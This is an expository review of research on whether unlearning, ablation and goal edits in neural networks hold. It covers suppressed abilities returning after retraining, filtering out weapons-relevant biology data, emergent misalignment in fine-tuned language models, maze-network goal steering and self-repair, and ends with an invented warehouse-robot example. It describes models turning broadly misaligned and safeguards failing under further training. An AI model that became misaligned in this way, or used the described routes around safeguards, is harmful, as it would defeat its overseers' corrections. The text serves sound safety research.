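Most "unlearning" methods fine-tune a language model until it stops showing an unwanted ability, rather than deleting any of its parts. Lee and colleagues tested three of these methods. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted material, another pushes its answers on that material towards pure guessing, and the third pushes its internal activations towards a random direction. All three also train the model to keep its other abilities. The suppressed abilities came back after a little training on the unwanted material.

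Distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the outputs of an old one, made the removal of an ability last much longer. Lee and colleagues suppressed an ability in one network and then trained a second network, with random starting weights, to copy it. The copy reproduced the original's behavior without the traces of the ability left in the original's weights. It also lacked the ability, and relearned it much more slowly than the original did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a network that had never seen the material.

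The quality of the first step matters here. After the third method, the arithmetic model still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% after the second method. The third method's copy also relearned faster.

#### Damaging the whole network

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed one and repairing it. They changed all of its weights according to

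new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise

When α is 0, the weights stay the same. As α rises, the old weights shrink and random noise makes up more of the new weights. β sets the strength of the noise. The researchers then trained the damaged network to copy the outputs of the suppressed one until it had recovered at least 95% of its performance on the wanted tasks, or had gone through the training data once.

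Greater damage to the weights made the unwanted ability return more slowly. Even an α of 0.2 visibly slowed the relearning of Korean, but arithmetic required an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method slowed relearning as much as training a new model on filtered data would, using 60 to 80% as much compute. The strength of the noise mattered less than α, and simply shrinking the weights also worked. Removing the traces of the ability required damaging the network as a whole, so they seem to be spread widely through the weights.

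The method was less successful on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, where Lee and colleagues targeted knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they trained the model too little after damaging it, since they used only a tiny fraction of the amount of text in its original training.

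Lo and colleagues also damaged a network and then trained it, but with the opposite result. Their retraining data for DistilBERT contained correctly labeled location names, so recovering the concept lowered the loss. Lee and colleagues trained their damaged networks to copy a model that no longer showed the unwanted ability, so recovering that ability would have raised the loss.

#### Leaving the material out from the start

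The most reliable way to avoid leaving traces of a function is never to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The stricter filter, which used a list of key terms, removed about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

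The researchers then trained the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topic. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of it than the model trained on unfiltered data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps of further training.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains small additions to the weights so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. Before any further training, the two methods protected the models about equally well. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to the topic. This did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic, but the models with circuit breaking rapidly regained theirs.

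A suppressed function can therefore come back even when the new data don't reward it, because the knowledge is still in the weights and unrelated training only has to disturb whatever holds it back. This result fits well with a 2023 description by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place.

Filtering also has limits as a safeguard. The filtered models could still answer questions on the topic when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. They also tried to overwrite the topic by training models on false documents about it. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents made them more familiar with the subject and so better at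 guessing.

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether a function stays away longer after deletion than after suppression. Lo and colleagues deleted neurons but did not compare the result with a network that lacked the function. Lee and colleagues had such a network for comparison, but they suppressed the function by fine-tuning. None of these experiments compared how fast the same function returned to the same model after each method.

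### Training with attention heads held off

In all of these experiments, the networks had already learned the function or could learn it freely afterwards. Keeping a part switched off throughout training shows whether the network needs it to learn at all.

Singh and colleagues did this with a transformer that has two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network has to give that character's label. The labels change at random from one input to the next, so the network can't memorise them and has to copy the right one from earlier in the input.

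After normal training the network was right 99.99% of the time, and several of the eight heads in the second layer had become induction heads. Switching off the strongest, head 3, lowered accuracy to about 98%. Switching off the other seven instead also gave about 98%. The weaker heads together could therefore perform the task about as well as head 3 alone.

This is redundancy, because all eight heads are in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can respond to an ablation.

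The researchers then trained eight new networks from the same starting weights, each with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer. Every network learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat more slowly than the full network did. Seven of the eight learned it with head 3 off, so head 3 was not necessary for learning the task.

Head 3 was also the quickest to learn when it was the only active head. Singh and colleagues suggest that it becomes the strongest head in the full network because it reduces the loss before the other heads do. The order of the other heads is harder to predict. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but among the slowest to learn alone, perhaps because head 3 normally speeds up its learning.

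If researchers prevent the strongest head from learning, another head will therefore probably learn the same function. The experiment used a very small network and a task that any single head could learn, so it does not show that large networks are equally flexible with more complex functions.

### Training with a concept held off

Researchers can apply the same approach to directions by projecting a concept out of the activations at every training step, rather than switching off a head. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced a version of this for language models called concept ablation fine-tuning, which aims to let a model learn from its training data without relying on an unwanted concept.

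Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied the idea to emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning that Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Nadaf looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the instruction differed, so the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to compute a small set of directions, or subspace, that was similar across four unrelated subjects.

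After ordinary fine-tuning on narrow bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, none of the 2,100 answers were misaligned in this way. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

Training did not find another route to broad misalignment in this experiment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the training data rewarded. The experiment is therefore a weak test of rerouting, because the block seems to have stopped most of what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. If the model had learned the narrow behaviour by other means without becoming broadly misaligned, that would have shown that the optimiser could work around the block and that nothing in the training favoured the side effect. The results come from one model, and Nadaf does not claim that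 they hold at other sizes.

Where the block was applied also mattered. When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, 26.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. A likely reason is that the model could already represent the reckless persona before fine-tuning. Training then only had to change when the persona became active, which it could do with weight changes outside the blocked subspace.

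#### When the network moves the concept

In experiments, an image classifier did learn another route through training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the vision model DINOv2 to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In their training pictures, every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so the background predicted the answer perfectly. A model that learned to use the background would fail on birds in unusual places.

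To discourage the model from relying on the background, the researchers found the direction in its activations that represented the background and added a penalty to the loss whenever the model's answer depended on that direction. When the penalty stayed fixed on the original direction, the answer stopped depending on it, but earlier layers began to represent the background along a different direction that the penalty did not cover.

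Recomputing the direction during training largely solved the problem. The background signal dropped sharply after each update but could grow again if the next update came too late. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept the penalty effective, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

A penalty that follows a concept as the model changes during retraining can have different effects depending on its form. One version penalised how strongly the model's answer responded to the direction representing the background, and the model stopped using the background but still represented it. Another version multiplied that response by how much of the direction was present in the activations. This product is also zero when the direction is absent, and the model stopped representing the background.

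Fel and colleagues also applied LEACE, the erasure method that equalises the average activations of two groups, at layer 9 while the whole model continued to train. A newly fitted linear readout at that layer could then barely distinguish water from land backgrounds, scoring 0.59 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A nonlinear readout still scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear readouts could detect the background again. The two backgrounds had the same average activations, but the activations still varied around those averages in different ways, and the later layers converted that difference into one that a linear readout could detect.

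These results differ from Nadaf's, but the experiments have too little in common to say why. The image model had a shortcut that gave the right answer on every training picture, and all of its weights could change. The penalty also discouraged the model from using a direction but did not prevent it, whereas Nadaf removed the subspace.

### What the optimiser strengthens

Each training step changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current examples, with no record of what an engineer removed. If a removed function would have lowered the loss, training strengthens any remaining path that can supply part of it. For this reason, Fel and colleagues avoid describing the result as concealment.

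They show that, in a simple linear model, a new representation of a concept grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the concept and the model's remaining error. Suppose the right answer is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land. After the background direction has been blocked, the model might give only 0.2 for waterbirds and −0.2 for landbirds. The errors are then 0.8 on water backgrounds and −0.8 on land backgrounds, so a new representation of the background grows quickly. If the model learns to recognise the birds themselves and its answers reach 0.95 and −0.95, the errors shrink to 0.05 and −0.05. Regrowth is then 16 times slower, even though nothing else prevents it.

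Each new block can therefore restart regrowth. It removes whatever the model was relying on, which increases the error and speeds up the next regrowth. Regrowth slows only as the model learns another way to do the task. An edit is more likely to last if the network has a different solution that works equally well on the training data, or if using the removed function wouldn't reduce the error on that data. In the second case, the function must also be gone from the weights, because training on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to restore knowledge that circuit breaking had only suppressed.

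## Judging whether an edit to a goal has held

Editing a goal means changing the internal variable that determines which outcomes a system pursues, not just one of its outputs. If an engineer stops a delivery robot from turning left at one corner, it may take another route to the same address. Changing the address should make the robot turn differently wherever the routes to the old and new addresses differ, and it should still drive as well as before.

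A trained network has no labelled place where its goal can be edited, and no established method reliably attributes goals to an agent, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). In that study, a language model navigated a grid towards a goal. Readouts trained on its activations recovered a rough map showing where the agent and the goal were. After the model had reasoned about its move, the activations held less information about the map and more about the next action. An edit to the goal's position might therefore work if made before the reasoning but fail if made after it.

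A variable that researchers can read may still be hard to change. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's activations during reasoning predicted how strongly the agent favoured one action over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But the researchers could not reliably steer the action by changing the same activations, for example by replacing parts of them with activations from a run in which the agent preferred a different action. Skipping a single attention or MLP block changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, but the researchers count this as disruption because the change wasn't aimed at a particular action.

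### Moving the target of a maze network

The experiment closest to editing a learned goal comes from Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a small image-processing network with 3.5 million parameters, which other researchers had trained with rewards to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

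Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese from the square where the two routes split, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the maze's layout influences which one it follows.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 values. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels mark the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the point where the routes split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

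They could also redirect the network by raising a single activation in one channel, after which it often headed for the matching spot in the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading directly to it. The score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those per-step probabilities, editing all 11 channels roughly doubles the chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

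Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they had not found.

It is also debatable whether these edits changed a goal. A false marker in a cheese channel changes where the network detects cheese, but the network may still pursue cheese as before. In another test, subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the network seek the cheese less, but it often behaved just as if the cheese were hidden.

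A second vector, for the top-right corner, comes closer to changing how much a goal counts. Adding it made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. Redundant parts, self-repair or a poorly chosen vector could explain this. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not measure how later layers responded. They also did not train the edited network further.

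### Changing a disposition to misbehave

The closest experiments in language models concern emergent misalignment, the side effect of narrow bad training described earlier. It is a broad disposition and not clearly a goal, but like a goal it affects many outputs.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of this misalignment in GPT-4o. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training and tested them by steering. One of the ten features that controlled the misalignment most strongly was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

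In tests on a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. This doesn't establish that the disposition was gone from the weights, since suppressed abilities can return quickly.

A direction found in one model may not be the right one to remove from another. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar misalignment directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04.

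They then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own misalignment direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the misalignment. These three conditions don't include a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction. The 1.30% that remained after the correct removal could come from other directions or from compensation, and the experiment did not test which.

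#### Blocking the features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice and added a penalty on 20 features that controlled the broad misalignment. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

penalty = max(0, current activation − original activation)²

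If the original activation is 1.0, a rise to 1.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, and a fall to 0.8 adds no penalty. For features whose activation falls with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the strongest penalty, that share fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, which makes this a better test of rerouting than Nadaf's experiment, where blocking a subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

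These results came after one pass through the training data. With more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether the features had changed meaning, later layers had learned to work around the penalty, or earlier layers had started using other features.

Their tests favour the last explanation. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which is some evidence that its features had not drifted. Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen. Replacing each new token's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present at that layer. A new search at that layer found other features that could steer misalignment, and penalising these along with the original set kept misalignment consistently lower.

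This is recovery through retraining, not self-repair, because the weights changed while the penalty was active. There is no known measurement of self-repair in a learned goal.

### Does self-repair defeat local edits?

The argument against local goal edits is that an engineer can change only the parts already linked to the goal. If other parts compensate, the system could keep pursuing the old goal after an edit that seemed to succeed.

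Much of the evidence from simpler behaviours supports this. Researchers can miss idle backups when they test components one at a time. Even a well-chosen core may carry only part of a signal. In the true-or-false task, inverting one or two core neurons removed just over half of the margin. In models with two such neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing both produced a larger response in later units than changing either one. With small changes, the joint response was larger than the sum of the separate ones, because the untouched neuron had been carrying part of the signal. The extra cheese-seeking circuits in the maze network also show that a search can miss relevant parts.

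Self-repair is usually partial, but partial repair of an action's score can fully preserve the behaviour an edit was meant to remove. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action behaves the same whether that action leads by 5 logits or by 0.5. If another action still scores higher after the repair, the original behaviour doesn't return. The percentage of the score that was repaired is therefore not enough to tell whether the edit has held.

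Researchers have mostly measured self-repair on single next-token logits, in tasks such as copying a name. Nobody has shown that a goal pursued over many steps has backups of the same kind. But longer tasks give a system more chances to recover, as when Llama-3.3-70B broke off a digression in its own text and started again. The risk that a network will undo an edit to a goal could therefore be lower or higher than the existing measurements suggest.

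The compensation may also be fixed arithmetic. If so, it would weaken a new goal's signal as well as the old one's, and an engineer could measure its slope and allow for it. This would make the problem more manageable than if the network detected edits and resisted them, though the old goal would still have survived. Fixed compensation of this kind has not been shown for goals.

Finally, an engineer can replace a goal's signal instead of deleting it. In the maze network, later layers used a false cheese marker much as they would a real one. If some backups act only when a task seems unfinished, a replacement that marks the task as finished might not trigger them. But counterweights respond to replacement too, so replacing a signal does not guarantee that the new one will determine the output. In the true-or-false task, Llama still favoured the right answers on average after Ahmad and colleagues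 inverted the core's signal.

The argument is therefore a reason not to trust an edit just because the edited parts look right, but it doesn't prove that local edits cannot work. For dispositions like emergent misalignment, there is more direct evidence of a function returning through further training than through self-repair.

### A sequence of tests

The tests below start with single choices and end with retraining, which takes the most computation. They need situations where the old and new goals require different actions, such as the squares in the maze where the routes split. The margin is the logit of the action that serves the old goal minus the logit of the action that serves the new one.

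1. Measure the direct effect of the located parts on this margin, then ablate them and see how far it falls. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation frozen shows how much of any compensation is rescaling.
2. Keep those parts ablated and look for others whose importance has grown. Ablate both groups together and compare the result with ablating the first group and random parts. Removing the whole first group matters because, as Gong and colleagues prove, the change in a candidate's effect then includes its interactions with any number of the removed parts. Tests of pairs would miss some of these.
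3. Replace the old signal in steps, using values that the parts take on real inputs. The right strength can differ between directions. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same strength to all features, at most 2.7% of steered answers contained a restart, well under half the rate they found when they set the strength for each feature separately.
4. Let the edited system complete whole tasks on new inputs, and check its other abilities. A system that can no longer do anything has also stopped pursuing its old goal.
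5. Train the edited system further, on unrelated data and then on data that reward the old goal. Do the same with a comparable system that never had the goal, and with one that has suffered similar but random damage.

The choice of inputs in step 4 can decide the result. If every test maze had its cheese far from the route to the corner, even an unedited maze network might seem to have lost the goal of reaching cheese. Li and colleagues similarly found that language models' answers tended to be less misaligned the further a prompt's activations were from those of the bad training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. A test made up of distant prompts would therefore underestimate the misalignment.

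Small changes in a question's wording also affect the score. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed the harmfulness score by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model, so an engineer should try many versions of each question. The engineer should also check the scoring by hand, because the scores from the language model used as a judge in the same study agreed only moderately with human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

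One short round of training is not enough for step 5, because the misalignment that Ustaomeroglu and Qu had blocked returned only after the first pass through the data.

The table shows how far each result supports a conclusion.

| Test | Result | What an engineer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The margin falls by about the full direct effect | There is no net compensation for these parts on this choice |
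| Measure | The margin falls by much less | Other parts compensate, or the direct effect overstated what these parts contribute on balance |
| Co-ablate | The added parts cause a much larger fall than random ones | The edit probably has to cover them too |
| Co-ablate | The added parts do no more than random ones | This search found no backups, though some may exist |
| Vary strength | The margin changes smoothly | Other strengths within the tested range should have predictable effects |
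| Vary strength | The margin jumps | Results from weak edits say little about stronger ones |
| New inputs | The system pursues the new goal and keeps its abilities | The edit works on inputs like these while the weights stay fixed |
| New inputs | The old goal appears in some situations | The edit is incomplete or depends on the context |
| Retrain | The old goal returns no faster than in the system that never had it | There is no sign of usable traces under this training |
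| Retrain | The old goal returns faster than that, or returns on unrelated data | Something that helps to rebuild the old goal is still in the weights |

None of the tests in the table shows that a goal is gone in every situation. A system can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to compensation, such as an edit in the wrong layer, so the results are most useful when considered together.

### An invented example

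The figures in this example are invented. A transformer controls a warehouse robot that has learned to take parcels to the north dock, and an engineer wants it to use the south dock instead. At junctions where the two routes split, the margin is the logit for the turn to the north minus the logit for the turn to the south. This margin averages 6.0 in the intact network.

The engineer finds five attention heads that favour the north dock, with a combined direct effect of 4.0. If nothing else changed, ablating them would leave a margin of 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0. The measured margin after the ablation is 4.8, so the rest of the network has restored 4.8 − 2.0 = 2.8, or 70% of the loss.

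The first verdict is that the edit has failed, only partly because of self-repair. At a margin of 4.8, the robot still favours the north turn by about 120 to 1. Without self-repair, it would still have favoured that turn by about 7 to 1, because the five heads supplied only part of the margin.

The engineer now keeps the five heads ablated and searches for others whose importance has grown. Six stand out.

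| Heads ablated | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Five located heads | 4.8 |
| Six newly found heads | 5.7 |
| Five located heads and six random heads | 4.6 |
| Five located heads and six newly found heads | 0.6 |

Ablating the two groups separately lowers the margin by 1.2 and 0.3, or 1.5 in total. Ablating them together lowers it by 5.4, 3.6 times as much. The six heads looked unimportant in the intact network, but they can largely preserve the robot's preference for the north dock when the first five are ablated. Ablating random heads has little effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

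The conclusion changes from "these heads hardly matter" to "the edit covered too few heads". Deleting the signal weakened the old preference for north but did not create one for south, so a robot that always takes the higher-scoring turn would still go north at an average junction.

So the engineer replaces the signal in all 11 heads with values from runs in which an instruction sent the robot to the south dock. Replacing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the signal gives margins of 3.3, 0.8, −1.7 and −4.4. The margin falls almost linearly, and full replacement favours the south turn by about 80 to 1.

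In 200 new warehouse layouts, the edited robot reaches the south dock 184 times, the north dock 6 times and neither dock 10 times. Before the edit, it reached the north dock 190 times, so it navigates about as well as before. The engineer can now say the edit redirects the robot in layouts like these, as long as the weights don't change.

To test that condition, the engineer makes the replacement permanent by changing the heads' weights, then trains the network for 1,000 steps on sorting parcels, a task that involves neither dock. The engineer also runs the same 1,000 steps on a second network, which was trained from the start to use the south dock.

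| Network | Trips to the north dock before sorting training | After sorting training |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | 3% | 41% |
| Never trained to use the north dock | 2% | 3% |

Nothing in the sorting data rewarded the north dock, and the comparison network hardly changed, so the edited network must have kept something that made the old behaviour easy to restore. This changes the verdict again, because it means the edit had suppressed the old goal without removing it. These figures don't show whether the same heads brought the goal back. Finding out would take another round of measurements on the retrained network.

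Suppose the edited network had instead stayed at 3%. The engineer would reward trips to the north dock in both networks and count the training steps each needed to use the dock reliably. If the edited network needed 900 steps and the other 950, with similar variation between repeated runs, the edited network would have no clear head start. The engineer could say that the edit had held under the training tested, but not that it would hold under every kind of training.
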